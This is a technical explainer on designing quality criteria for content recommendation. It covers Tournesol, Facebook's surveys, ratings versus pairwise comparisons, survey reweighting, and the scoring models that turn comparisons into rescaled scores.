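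The answer options matter too. Workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. They considered "worth your time" a low bar that doesn't separate posts that are somewhat worth it from those that are very much worth it. A ranking needs that distinction most at the top of the list. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues note in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) that many items there may already have the maximum rating. YouTube addressed the problem in a 2018 survey by offering mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Another solution is to ask people to compare items.

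YouTube's descriptive labels show why someone liked or disliked a video, which a star rating can't do. They work best for questions the viewer can answer better than anyone else, such as which of two videos they found funnier. *YouTube Comedy Slam Preference Data* contains about 1.7 million votes on that question. The label "misleading" works less well, because a viewer who was misled will say the video was informative. Tournesol's reliability criterion has the same problem, and collecting more answers doesn't solve it if most viewers share the false belief.

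Google pays raters to judge search results by a public guide. In Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), the researcher Jonathan Stray says the guide is about 200 pages long. Paid raters can learn a long definition that volunteers would never read, so their answers should depend less on each rater's own understanding of a word and more on the people who wrote the guide. A rater's verdict isn't evidence of what users want unless someone checks it against the users' own answers.

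Companies' descriptions of their surveys can leave unclear whether respondents are judging content's value to themselves or to the public. According to Nieman Lab's *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want* (2021), Facebook announced that it would use more direct feedback to learn what content people "find most valuable", which could mean either.

### Facebook's "good for the world" surveys

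Facebook has used the phrase "good for the world" in two surveys. One asks whether Facebook itself is good for the world, and versions of it date to 2012, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook asks users whether they think it’s ‘good for the world’*. The other asks about posts, and its results affected ranking.

In 2020 an internal Facebook analysis compared users' judgments of posts with how many people saw them. Users called very widely seen posts, especially the top 1–2%, "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

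According to the New York Times article *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. This made objectionable content less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team next tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Objectionable posts were more common in people's feeds than in the first test, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. Facebook used the survey to choose which posts to demote, but decided how strongly to demote them largely by the effect on visits.

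The finding about reach doesn't show that wide distribution favours harmful posts. A post that spreads widely also reaches people outside its usual audience, who may be quicker to condemn it. The question is also ambiguous. Someone who sees an accurate report of a massacre might answer "bad for the world" because the massacre was bad, even if the reporting was useful.

Former employees have also said that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That is a sensible way to choose a survey question, but it means the correlation isn't independent evidence that the other measures are right. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a controversial demotion.

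Ranking content by its personal benefit to users can also have public effects. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. At least for political posts, asking about personal benefit seems to have pushed the ranking in a similar direction to asking about public benefit.

### Whose values the criteria express

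A critic can object that any list of criteria reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Tournesol has a criterion for diversity and inclusion but none for tradition, faith or patriotism, and "encourages better habits" assumes that people agree on which habits are better. Hoang conceded in 2020 that even science communicators disagree about what quality is, and said that full agreement on what is important is probably hopeless.

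One reply is that a ranking without such a list also reflects values. Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Facebook's parent company Meta, told Hendrix that "not making a choice is still a choice" and that optimising political and health content for engagement isn't the natural state of things. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang similarly acknowledged the problem of bias in crowdsourced judgments but thought crowdsourcing was a sensible replacement for systems that put advertising views ahead of most other things. This shows that no ranking is neutral, but not that Tournesol chose the right nine optional criteria.

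Tournesol's default criterion protects better against narrow criteria, because contributors can prefer a video for any reason, including ones the founders never thought of. Users can also reduce the weight of a criterion they dislike when they search for videos. Changing the weights doesn't help with a missing criterion, since users can't increase the weight of something that contributors have never judged.

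Hoang suggested that voting methods would be needed to agree on what is important. But voting on videos under an existing list of criteria doesn't settle which criteria should be on the list. A project could partly address this by asking contributors to explain a sample of their default judgments in their own words. If the same reason kept coming up and matched none of the criteria, that would be a good argument for adding a new criterion. Publishing the criteria at least lets outsiders make this argument, which is harder when a company picks its survey questions in private.

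### Testing a criterion before using it

Before using a criterion to rank content, designers can test it by having several people judge each of a few hundred items. The items should include a random sample of everything the system might recommend, as well as some that should score differently on different criteria, such as clear explanations of false theories.

The designers can then check whether people agree. *Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024) illustrates a standard method. The researchers randomly split each video's ratings into two equal halves, calculated a score from each half, and compared the results. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, the usual estimate of the reliability of the full set is

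reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

With *r* = 0.6, for example, the reliability is 0.75. If reliability is low, the designers should ask the same people again a few weeks later. People who contradict their earlier answers probably found the question unclear. If they repeat their answers but disagree with one another, the criterion may be measuring a real difference in values, which a better definition won't remove.

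The test should use the kind of people who will later make the judgments. In the same study, a pilot group and a crowdsourced group both rated 320 videos, and the pilot group rated poor videos lower and good videos higher than the crowdsourced group did.

People can agree closely about quality while judging the wrong thing. *Modeling Health Video Consumption Behaviors on Social Media* (2023) describes how viewers decide whether to believe health videos. Their signs of credibility included the title, the cover image, careful editing and the creator's personality, and one participant said that a million views was probably enough. Viewers who all relied on such signs could agree closely about a video's reliability without checking its claims.

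The designers can test for this kind of spill-over by showing the same video to randomly chosen groups with and without its view count and channel name. If the reliability score differs between the groups, people are partly judging popularity or reputation. Considering reputation can be reasonable, since a channel's record is some evidence about its next video, but a view count is much weaker evidence.

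General liking can also inflate scores when people who enjoy a video give it high marks for everything. The designers can detect this by having one group judge clarity, another judge reliability and a third judge both. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.7 when they come from the same people and at 0.4 when they come from different groups of the same size and consistency. Much of the correlation in the third group then comes from the judges rather than the videos.

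The scores from separate groups are also the better ones for measuring overlap between criteria. Random error makes a correlation look smaller than it is, and the usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two criteria each have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.4 between them rises to 0.8 after correction for measurement error. The weak correlations in Tournesol's 2021 data may also understate how closely the criteria are related, because scores based on only a few comparisons contain a lot of error. After the correction, the designers should repeat the analysis among the best items and look at the items on which the criteria disagree before dropping either criterion.

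Anyone using these ratings also needs to know why answers are missing. Tournesol lets contributors skip a criterion or rate their confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 counts as a skip. A skip could mean that the criterion doesn't apply, that the contributor can't tell, or that they are tired of rating. Platforms can also ask questions where they don't apply. Gray reported in *Facebook ‘Bug’ Asks Users* (2018) that people were seeing "Does this post contain hate speech?" on Facebook posts about dogs and sandwiches.

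*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, marks in advance which criteria don't suit a given prompt and leaves them out of the average. A platform can't easily do that for millions of videos, but it can offer separate buttons for "doesn't apply" and "can't tell".

The "can't tell" answers need particular care. Suppose 100 people watch a video about viruses, 20 of them judge its reliability, and 18 of those call it reliable. The resulting score of 90% can be misleading because it covers only the viewers who felt able to judge, and confident viewers aren't necessarily well informed. The designers could ask a few experts to check a sample of such videos. If the experts often disagree with the confident viewers, the platform should not use the score as a measure of reliability, however many people answer.

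## Collecting judgments: comparisons, ratings and surveys

After choosing its criteria, a project must decide how to collect people's judgments. People can rate one item at a time, compare two items, or answer a short question that a platform shows to randomly chosen viewers. The format affects how well the answers distinguish between good items, and who answers.

### Ratings against comparisons

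A rating often takes a single click, so platforms can collect a lot of them, but people use the same scale differently. If very rigorous viewers rate a maths video and easy-going viewers rate a video on another topic, the maths video may get the lower reliability score even if it is more reliable. This is one reason Hoang and colleagues built Tournesol around comparisons in 2021. A strict viewer and a lenient one can still agree on which of two videos is better. Hoang and colleagues also expected contributors to overuse the ends of a rating scale.

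Ratings also separate the best items poorly. Suppose the chance that a viewer likes an item follows an S-shaped curve, depending on how far the item's score is above the point where half of viewers would click "like". Suppose also that the chance of preferring one item to another follows the same curve, depending on the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. The table shows roughly how many answers are then needed to tell apart two items whose scores differ by one point, with an expected difference twice its standard error.

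| Scores of the two items | Chance of a like | Ratings needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | 67 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 95% and 98% | 580 | 15 |

Nearly everyone likes both of the excellent items, so counting likes is a slow way to find the better one. If one comparison takes as much effort as eight ratings, 15 comparisons take as much effort as 120 ratings. It then takes less effort to distinguish the two middling items with ratings and the two excellent ones with comparisons.

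Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, proved that ranking items from ratings can require far more data than ranking them from comparisons. In their model, all users agree on the order of the items and make no mistakes, but each user likes only the items above a personal threshold. The platform can order two items only if it finds a user whose threshold lies between them, and it doesn't know anyone's threshold in advance. A near-perfect ranking of *n* items requires on the order of *n*² users, whereas sorting by comparisons requires on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons. For 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, that is a million users against about ten thousand comparisons. A rougher ranking, with items typically a few places from their correct positions, requires only about as many users as items and may be good enough for a recommendation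 list.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings per category. Each expert rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of them, on five aspects such as composition. Agreement between experts, measured from 0 to 1 by Kendall's *W*, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

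The ratings were still useful because a comparison shows only that one painting is better than another, not whether either is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore fixed the 1–5 scale using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these anchors, the results of two scoring methods differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. A platform needs such a scale if it wants to stop recommending videos below a certain standard, but not if it only wants to rank them.

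### How much effort a comparison takes

How much extra effort comparison takes depends on the task. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022) reports that tests in which people watch two clips cost about twice as much as tests with one. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in how long people took to judge captions by comparing or by rating. Participants said comparing felt more natural, because when rating they often had to reread a caption before settling on a number.

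Most of the effort in judging long videos goes into watching them. Someone who has seen neither of two 20-minute videos must watch for 40 minutes before making a comparison that takes seconds. Fageot and colleagues point out that comparing a new video with one the person already knows may take little more effort than rating the new one. The person must still remember the older video well enough to compare the two.

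In 2024 Hoang and colleagues accepted that the extra mental effort of making comparisons probably means fewer contributors stay, but suggested it might also lead to more thoughtful judgments.

### Combining the two formats

In February 2026 Fageot and colleagues published a model called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings) that uses both kinds of answer. It treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item that sits on the border between a good rating and a bad one. If θ is an item's score, then

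- the answer to "*a* or *b*?" depends on θ*ₐ* − θ*_b*
- the rating of *a* depends on θ*ₐ* − θ₀

where θ₀ is the score of the imaginary item. The model learns this threshold from the data along with the other scores, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a neutral rating. If people give good ratings to nearly everything, the model mostly lowers the threshold rather than concluding that everything is excellent. But all the ratings share one threshold, so the model doesn't by itself correct for strict and lenient raters.

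The researchers tested SCoRa on simulated data. They assigned true scores to 100 items, generated answers from those scores, and measured how well SCoRa recovered the scores from the answers. In the first test, a comparison was assumed to take as much effort as a rating, the pairs were random, and people could answer on a continuous scale. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix did almost equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

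The mix came out ahead when the researchers changed several things together:

- The measure of accuracy gave much more weight to the top items. Each extra point of true score multiplied an item's weight by about 2.7.
- The true scores were more spread out, so a few items were far better than the rest.
- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- The ratings came first, and the computer then chose pairs for comparison mostly from the items that had rated well.

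Mixing ratings and comparisons helped most with a budget of 100,000, where a rating cost 1 and a comparison cost 8. In that setting, all answers were yes or no, and the items belonged to five known groups that the model could use. The weighted correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mix. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget.

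That budget is very large for 100 items. It allows 1,000 ratings of each item, or enough comparisons for each item to appear in 250, whereas the average video on Tournesol has appeared in about 11. The gains were smaller with smaller budgets. The simulated people also answered exactly as the model assumes people do, so the test can't show how well the method works with real people.

Some of the gain may come from choosing pairs well rather than from the ratings themselves, because the comparisons-only version had to use random pairs. To check this, Fageot and colleagues also tried using comparisons for the first round, so that they could choose the later pairs in both versions. They used five-level ratings and a budget of 10,000, and each comparison took up three times as much of the budget as a rating. Starting with ratings still gave the best result.

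A platform could follow the same plan by using likes to find a few hundred promising videos and then asking for comparisons among them. The simulations make this reasonable to try, but a platform would have to test it on its own users before relying on it.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* items, so Tournesol's 35,000 videos form about 612 million pairs, too many for people to compare. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) notes that most comparisons in a complete set add little to the quality of the resulting scores.

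Comparing random pairs is especially wasteful at the start. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, give the example of comparing the two worst items in a collection, which may produce a clear answer but doesn't help find the best ones. Their method for finding the best *k* items chooses each question based on the answers so far, concentrating on items that could plausibly fall on either side of the cut-off. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give a rough picture early on, and comparisons can gradually replace them as fewer items remain in contention. In simulations, the method outperformed the few existing alternatives.

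Comparisons can also provide evidence about items that nobody compared directly. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, that is some evidence that A is better than D.

This kind of inference works only if the comparisons link the items. Suppose people compare ten excellent documentaries with one another, and ten mediocre ones with one another, but never compare across the two groups. Their answers would not show which group is better. Scoring software that starts by assuming scores are near zero would give both groups the same average. One comparison across the groups would link them, but a careless answer to it could move one whole group up or down relative to the other.

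A chain of *n* − 1 comparisons can link *n* items, but errors add up along it. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error across 16 links is four times the error across one. Good designs therefore keep the chains short. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, and at most two comparisons linked any two paintings. In a test set where they had compared every pair, rankings from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with the full ranking.

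Even half of all pairs is too many to compare in a large collection. For a separate task, the same researchers had an AI model compare a reference pool of 50 images with one another, and then compare each further image with 10 of those 50. For 1,000 items, this takes 1,225 + 950 × 10 = 10,725 comparisons, instead of 499,500 for every pair. Human judges could use the same design if they know the items in the pool.

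Ratings can also link items. In SCoRa, each rating compares an item with the same imaginary item, so one rating per item is enough to put them all on one scale.

On Tournesol, where contributors choose their own pairs, the network of comparisons had a dense centre in May 2021, but many videos had only weak links to most of the others. Hoang and colleagues wanted the site to suggest pairs that would strengthen these links or include rarely judged videos. To keep the effort low, they also wanted it to suggest videos the contributor had watched recently. These aims conflict when the most useful video is one the contributor has never seen. One compromise would be to let contributors pick the first video, and then suggest a second that they and many others have already judged.

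### Ties, skips and confidence

A comparison form needs different answers for "equally good" and "I don't know". On Tournesol's slider, the middle position means the two videos deserve similar scores. But in the scoring model Tournesol used in 2021, that answer had no effect, as if the contributor had skipped the question. Hoang and colleagues pointed out this flaw themselves, and the model in use since September 2023 counts a middle answer as evidence that the scores are close.

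Contributors should be able to skip one criterion and still submit the others. If the form forces them to answer, people who can't judge a video's reliability may well leave the slider in the middle, and the software will record a tie even though they made no judgment.

Tournesol's optional confidence ratings affect both a contributor's own scores and their influence on the global scores. This makes sense only if people are more accurate when they feel confident. If contributors repeat some comparisons later and change their confident answers as often as their hesitant ones, the project should stop giving confident answers extra weight.

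### Who gives the judgments

A volunteer project collects judgments only from people who choose to take part. Tournesol relied heavily on a few contributors in 2021, and Hoang and colleagues also expected young, male, technically minded people to be overrepresented, as in many online projects. They asked contributors for demographic details to study the imbalance. The scoring software limits how far any one person can move a global score, which reduces the influence of the most active contributors, but the opinions of people who never joined are still missing.

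Paying people gives a project more control over who judges and what they watch. Naderi and Cutler paid crowd workers to rate the picture quality of compressed videos. They hid test clips among the videos, some of known quality and others containing a written instruction to choose a particular score. Across five runs, they discarded an average of 29% of submissions for failing these or other checks. Scores from submissions that passed had a correlation of 0.96 with laboratory results, compared with 0.57 for those that failed on the clips of known quality. Part of this difference arose because there were fewer failed submissions to average.

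The accuracy of the scores levelled off at about 40 votes per clip. That number may not apply to judgments about what deserves recommending, where people can disagree for good reasons and no laboratory test can give the right answer. The checks would still be useful, especially recording whether the person played the whole video.

Enthusiasts can't volunteer themselves for a random item-level survey. This also makes the survey harder to manipulate than buttons for reporting or hiding posts, which some people use strategically to affect what others see, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Survey answers are sparse, though. Suppose a platform shows a survey after one view in 1,000, and one in ten of the viewers who see it respond. A video with a million views then gets 100 answers, and a video with 10,000 views gets one.

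Surveying a random sample of views over-represents people who watch a lot. Someone who watches 100 videos a week is ten times as likely to get a survey as someone who watches ten. Most respondents also chose to watch the video, so their answers may not show what other people would think of it.

### Reweighting survey answers

Choosing viewers at random doesn't prevent bias if many of them ignore the survey. If a platform asks 1,000 random viewers of a video whether it was worth their time, and the channel's subscribers are much more likely to answer than everyone else, the responses will overrepresent subscribers.

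| | Subscribers | Other viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the survey | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Said "yes" | 108 (90%) | 40 (50%) | 148 (74%) |

The raw result is 74%, but subscribers gave 60% of the answers and make up only 20% of the viewers. To correct for this, the platform can let each answer stand for everyone in the same group who saw the survey. A subscriber's answer gets a weight of 200/120 ≈ 1.7, and any other viewer's answer gets 800/80 = 10. The reweighted result is

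0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mainly on the 80 answers from other viewers. The standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who answered are like the people who didn't. Suppose that only 30% of the 720 other viewers who ignored the survey (216) would have said "yes", because most of them were bored by the video. Then 256 of the 800 other viewers liked it, and if the 90% figure for subscribers is right, the true result is (180 + 256)/1,000, or about 44%. Nothing in the 200 answers would reveal the error. Without an assumption about the 800 people who didn't answer, the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

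Dividing viewers into more groups, for example by age or by how much of the video they watched, can make the assumption more plausible. But the platform has to know how large each group is, and it can't reweight a group in which nobody answered. Small groups are risky too. If Tournesol had only two contributors over 70, reweighting by age would make their personal tastes stand for everyone over 70. Reweighting by age and sex also wouldn't correct for how much people care about recommendations, and Tournesol's volunteers probably care more than others of the same age and sex.

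A better remedy is to collect some of the missing answers. The platform could pick 50 of the 720 silent viewers at random and offer them a reward for answering the same question. If 45 replied and only 14 said "yes", the platform would know that 58% was much too high.

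## Turning comparisons into scores

After inferring each contributor's scores, Tournesol's software puts them on a common scale and converts the results into the numbers on the site. It does this separately for every quality criterion.

### Yes-or-no comparisons

In its basic form, the Bradley-Terry model needs people to say only which of two items is better. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Suppose each video has a positive strength γ, and people choose between two videos in proportion to their strengths:

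P(*a* beats *b*) = γ*ₐ* / (γ*ₐ* + γ*_b*)

A video of strength 3 then beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. It is easier to work with scores that can take any value, so let each video's score be θ = ln γ, and let *d* = θ*ₐ* − θ*_b* be the difference between two scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by γ*ₐ* gives

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

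The software then looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If someone prefers A to B in three comparisons out of four, the best fit gives A a 3/4 probability of being preferred, so *d* = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. In practice, the software minimises a *loss*, the sum of −ln(probability of the answer) over all comparisons, which gives the same result.

The answers don't completely determine the scores. Only differences between scores affect the fit, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. If A wins every comparison, *d* has no best value, because a larger difference always makes the answers more probable.

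### Why a slider needs a different model

Tournesol's slider has 21 positions. The answer can be written as a number *r* from −1 (strongest preference for *b*) through 0 (equal) to 1 (strongest preference for *a*). A simple way to use such answers is to replace *d* with *rd* in the Bradley-Terry formula, so each comparison adds ln(1 + exp(−*rd*)) to the loss.

If the contributor answers "equal", *r* is 0 and the comparison adds ln 2 to the loss whatever the scores are. The answer therefore has no effect on the scores, which was the flaw in Tournesol's 2021 model. For any *r* above 0, the loss keeps falling as *d* grows, so even a slight preference pushes the two scores apart without limit.

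### The model Tournesol adopted

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, developed the model that replaced it. The designer only has to specify how people would move the slider if two videos were equally good. Tournesol assumes that every position would then be equally likely. When *a* is better by *d*, the model multiplies the probability of each position by exp(*rd*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Treating the slider as continuous, this gives

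p(*r* | *d*) = *d* · exp(*rd*) / (exp(*d*) − exp(−*d*))

With *d* = 2, for example, a full-strength answer for *a* is about 55 times as likely as a full-strength answer for *b*. The average answer is

coth *d* − 1/*d*

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. This average is 0 for equal videos, 0.5 when *d* is about 1.8, and 0.9 when *d* is 10. It never quite reaches 1.

The assumption about equal videos is questionable, since people who think two videos are equally good presumably leave the slider near the middle. If so, the model overestimates the noise in their answers.

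The model also needs a *prior*, an assumption about the scores before any comparisons. Tournesol assumes that they follow a bell curve around zero, with a prior weight of 0.02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7. The full loss for one contributor is

loss = 0.01 × (sum of all θ²) + sum over comparisons of [ln(sinh *d* / *d*) − *rd*]

where sinh *d* = (exp(*d*) − exp(−*d*))/2, and 0.01 is half the prior weight. For an "equal" answer, the term in square brackets is smallest when *d* = 0, so the answer now pulls the two scores together. The prior also ensures that exactly one set of scores minimises the loss, and that each contributor's scores average zero.

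Hoang and colleagues use a physical analogy in which each video is a pebble in a valley and each comparison is a spring between two pebbles. The prior pulls the pebbles towards the bottom of the valley, while the springs hold some of them apart. The scores are the positions where the pebbles come to rest.

The 21 slider positions were a compromise between precision and simplicity. In simulations with 500 items, scores became more accurate with more positions, approaching the accuracy of a continuous slider. But the simulations used answers generated by the model itself, so they don't show that real people can use 21 positions consistently.

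### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a contributor has made only one comparison. The two scores average zero, so they are *d*/2 and −*d*/2, and the prior adds 0.005*d*² to the loss. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

0.01*d* + coth *d* − 1/*d* = *r*

The table gives the solutions, along with the results of simply putting *r* × *d* into the Bradley-Terry formula with the same prior.

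| Slider answer *r* | Score difference, Tournesol's model | Score difference, adapted Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.4 |

In the adapted Bradley-Terry model, a barely noticeable preference produces a larger score difference than a full-strength one. In Tournesol's model, stronger preferences produce larger differences, as they should, but equal slider movements have very unequal effects. Moving the slider from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.29 points, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 adds 3.8.

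The difference of 10 comes mostly from the prior, because without it a full-strength answer would push the scores apart without limit. With a prior weight of 0.2 the difference would be about 3.2, and with 0.002 it would be about 32. Hoang and colleagues tried both weights on Tournesol's data. With 0.2, videos needed many comparisons to reach very high or low scores, but with 0.002 the researchers worried that a single comparison might be enough.

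Extreme answers also add up over many comparisons. If a contributor prefers one video to 17 others at full strength each time, and makes no other comparisons, that video scores about 28. At half strength, it scores only about 1.7. Two people with the same opinions could easily produce scores this different just because one of them tends to push the slider to the end.

This helps explain why Tournesol's scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Even after rescaling, Hoang and colleagues found many scores more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. At most one value in 900 can be that far out in any dataset, but on a bell curve there would be none.

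### How certain a score is

A score based on one comparison could easily be wrong, so the software also estimates an uncertainty for each score. In the 2023 version, this is

uncertainty = 1 / √(sum of (1/*d*² − 1/sinh² *d*))

where the sum covers all the contributor's comparisons involving that video, and an exact tie contributes 1/3. After a single half-strength comparison, the preferred video has a score of 0.86 with an uncertainty of 2.2. After a full-strength one, it has a score of 5 with an uncertainty of 10. Four similar comparisons would halve the uncertainty.

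Hoang and colleagues replaced this in 2024 with separate uncertainties for each direction. The software now calculates how far a score could move up or down, with the others fixed, before the contributor's answers became about 2.7 times less probable. In the half-strength example, the preferred video's score could fall by 2.6 or rise by 4.5. In the full-strength example, it could fall by 6.3, but its upward uncertainty is infinite because a higher score only makes a full-strength answer more probable. Later stages give uncertain scores less influence, which partly protects the results from people who often use the ends of the slider.

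Neither method detects contradictory answers. Suppose someone prefers video A to B, B to C, and C to A, each at half strength. As Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can represent a circle of preferences. Tournesol's model gives all three videos a score of zero, with an uncertainty of 1.2 by the 2023 formula, which is lower than the 2.2 for someone who made one clear comparison. The uncertainty depends on the number of comparisons and on the fitted scores, but not on how well those scores match the answers. A project looking for inconsistent contributors has to check this match separately.

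### Monotonicity

A scoring model is *monotone* if preferring an item more never lowers its score. Without this property, praising a video could lower its score, and contributors might start answering tactically instead of honestly. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that their model is monotone. If a contributor moves the slider further towards a video and changes nothing else, that video's score goes up.

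*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that, in the same model, the video's lead over every other video also never shrinks, so it can't drop in that contributor's ranking.

These guarantees cover strengthening an existing preference or adding a new one at full strength. Adding a mild preference for a video can still lower its score. Suppose a contributor's other comparisons put A four points ahead of B, so the model predicts an answer of about 0.75 if the contributor compares the two directly. If the actual answer is 0.5, A's lead shrinks and its score falls. This is reasonable, because the answer is evidence that the lead was too large, but it could surprise a contributor who was trying to help A. Monotonicity also means that someone who cares only about promoting A does best by always choosing full strength.

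### Keeping monotonicity when scores use item features

The model gives a score of zero to any video the contributor hasn't compared, even if it comes from a channel they have praised many times. Using features of the videos, such as the channel or topic, can improve these estimates but can also break monotonicity.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-feature example to show that judging an item better than another can lower its score. For illustration, suppose a video's score is a weight times the number of sources it cites. Video A cites one source and B cites two, so with a weight of 3, A scores 3 and B scores 6. A contributor then says that A is better, so the model has to reduce the weight, say to 2. A's score falls to 2 and B's to 4. A third video that scores 2.5 because of some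 other feature was behind A before the comparison and is ahead of it afterwards.

In this example A did gain on B, since the gap shrank from 3 points to 2. Bareilles and colleagues proved that this weaker property holds for a broad class of models, including some that developers use to train language models on human preferences. Under some technical conditions, adding a full-strength preference with a very small weight never moves the gap in the wrong direction. But the preferred item's own score can fall. When the researchers trained six versions of Meta's Llama language model on pairs of responses, the preferred response's score sometimes fell and the rejected one's sometimes rose.

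The weaker property isn't enough for a recommendation list, because the list ranks each video against all the others, including videos that the contributor has never compared it with.

The channel is a safe feature. Fageot and colleagues proved that the model stays monotone if a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score for the video itself. Praising one video then also raises the channel's score, so a new video from the same channel starts above zero. In simulations with 20 items, this model needed far fewer comparisons than the original to reach the same accuracy. However, the simulated items resembled others in their group, so the gain on YouTube would depend on how consistent its channels are.

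Other features do not always guarantee monotonicity. When the researchers generated features at random, monotonicity was less likely to be guaranteed if there were many more items than features, and more likely if each item had its own separate score. Two sets of features that each guarantee monotonicity can also fail to do so when combined, so a designer who adds topics to a model that already uses channels would have to check the combination.

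### Why contributors' scores are not on one scale

Each contributor's scores average zero, whatever they chose to watch. So if one person compares only excellent documentaries and another only poor ones, the best of the poor ones will score higher than the worst of the excellent ones.

People also differ in how strongly they express themselves, so two contributors with the same opinion may choose half and full strength. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of scientific reviewing, where junior reviewers may choose "weak accept" when others would choose "strong accept". The paper therefore treats a person's scores as having no fixed unit or zero point, so multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change their meaning.

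The software has to compare people with one another, using the videos they have in common, because adjusting each person's scores separately doesn't solve the problem. If it stretched everyone's scores to run from 0 to 100, and someone had judged only excellent documentaries, the worst of them would get 0. Allouah and colleagues proved that no reasonable method of this kind can reliably recover the right scores when people judge different items, even if they all agree.

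### Rescaling, step by step

Their method, Mehestan, does this by finding a multiplier and a shift for each contributor. The original version compares every contributor with every other. This was too slow for Tournesol's small server, and many contributors had judged too few videos to be compared with most others. Tournesol therefore starts with a reference group of the 100 most active contributors who have at least a minimum trust score. It puts these 100 on a common scale and then fits everyone else to them.

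Suppose Anna is in the reference group and Ben isn't. Both have judged videos A, B and C many times. Ben mostly watches excellent videos, so his scores for these three are lower than Anna's.

| Video | Anna's score | Ben's score | Ben's score × 1.6 | Shift needed to match Anna | Ben's rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | −4.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | −1 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 |

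1. For each pair of videos, divide the gap between Anna's scores by the gap between Ben's. This gives 4/2 = 2 for A and B, 4/3 ≈ 1.33 for B and C, and 8/5 = 1.6 for A and C.
2. Take the median of these ratios, 1.6, as Ben's multiplier.
3. Multiply Ben's scores by 1.6 and subtract the results from Anna's scores. This gives 5.8, 6.6 and 5.8.
4. Take the median of these differences, 5.8, as Ben's shift.
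5. Multiply all of Ben's scores by 1.6 and add 5.8, including his scores for videos that Anna has never seen.

Suppose Ben gave video D a score of 0 and Anna gave video E a score of 2. E ranks above D until rescaling raises D's score to 5.8, which puts D first. Ben's ranking of his videos stays the same, because multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant can't change their order.

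With more than one reference contributor, the software finds a multiplier for Ben relative to each of them and combines the results, then does the same for the shift. It also uses a robust median instead of an ordinary one, which limits how much any one shared video can change the result. Under the 2023 settings, three shared videos could shift Ben's scores by at most 3 points instead of 5.8. D would still move ahead of E, but Ben's scores would remain too low until he and Anna had more videos in common.

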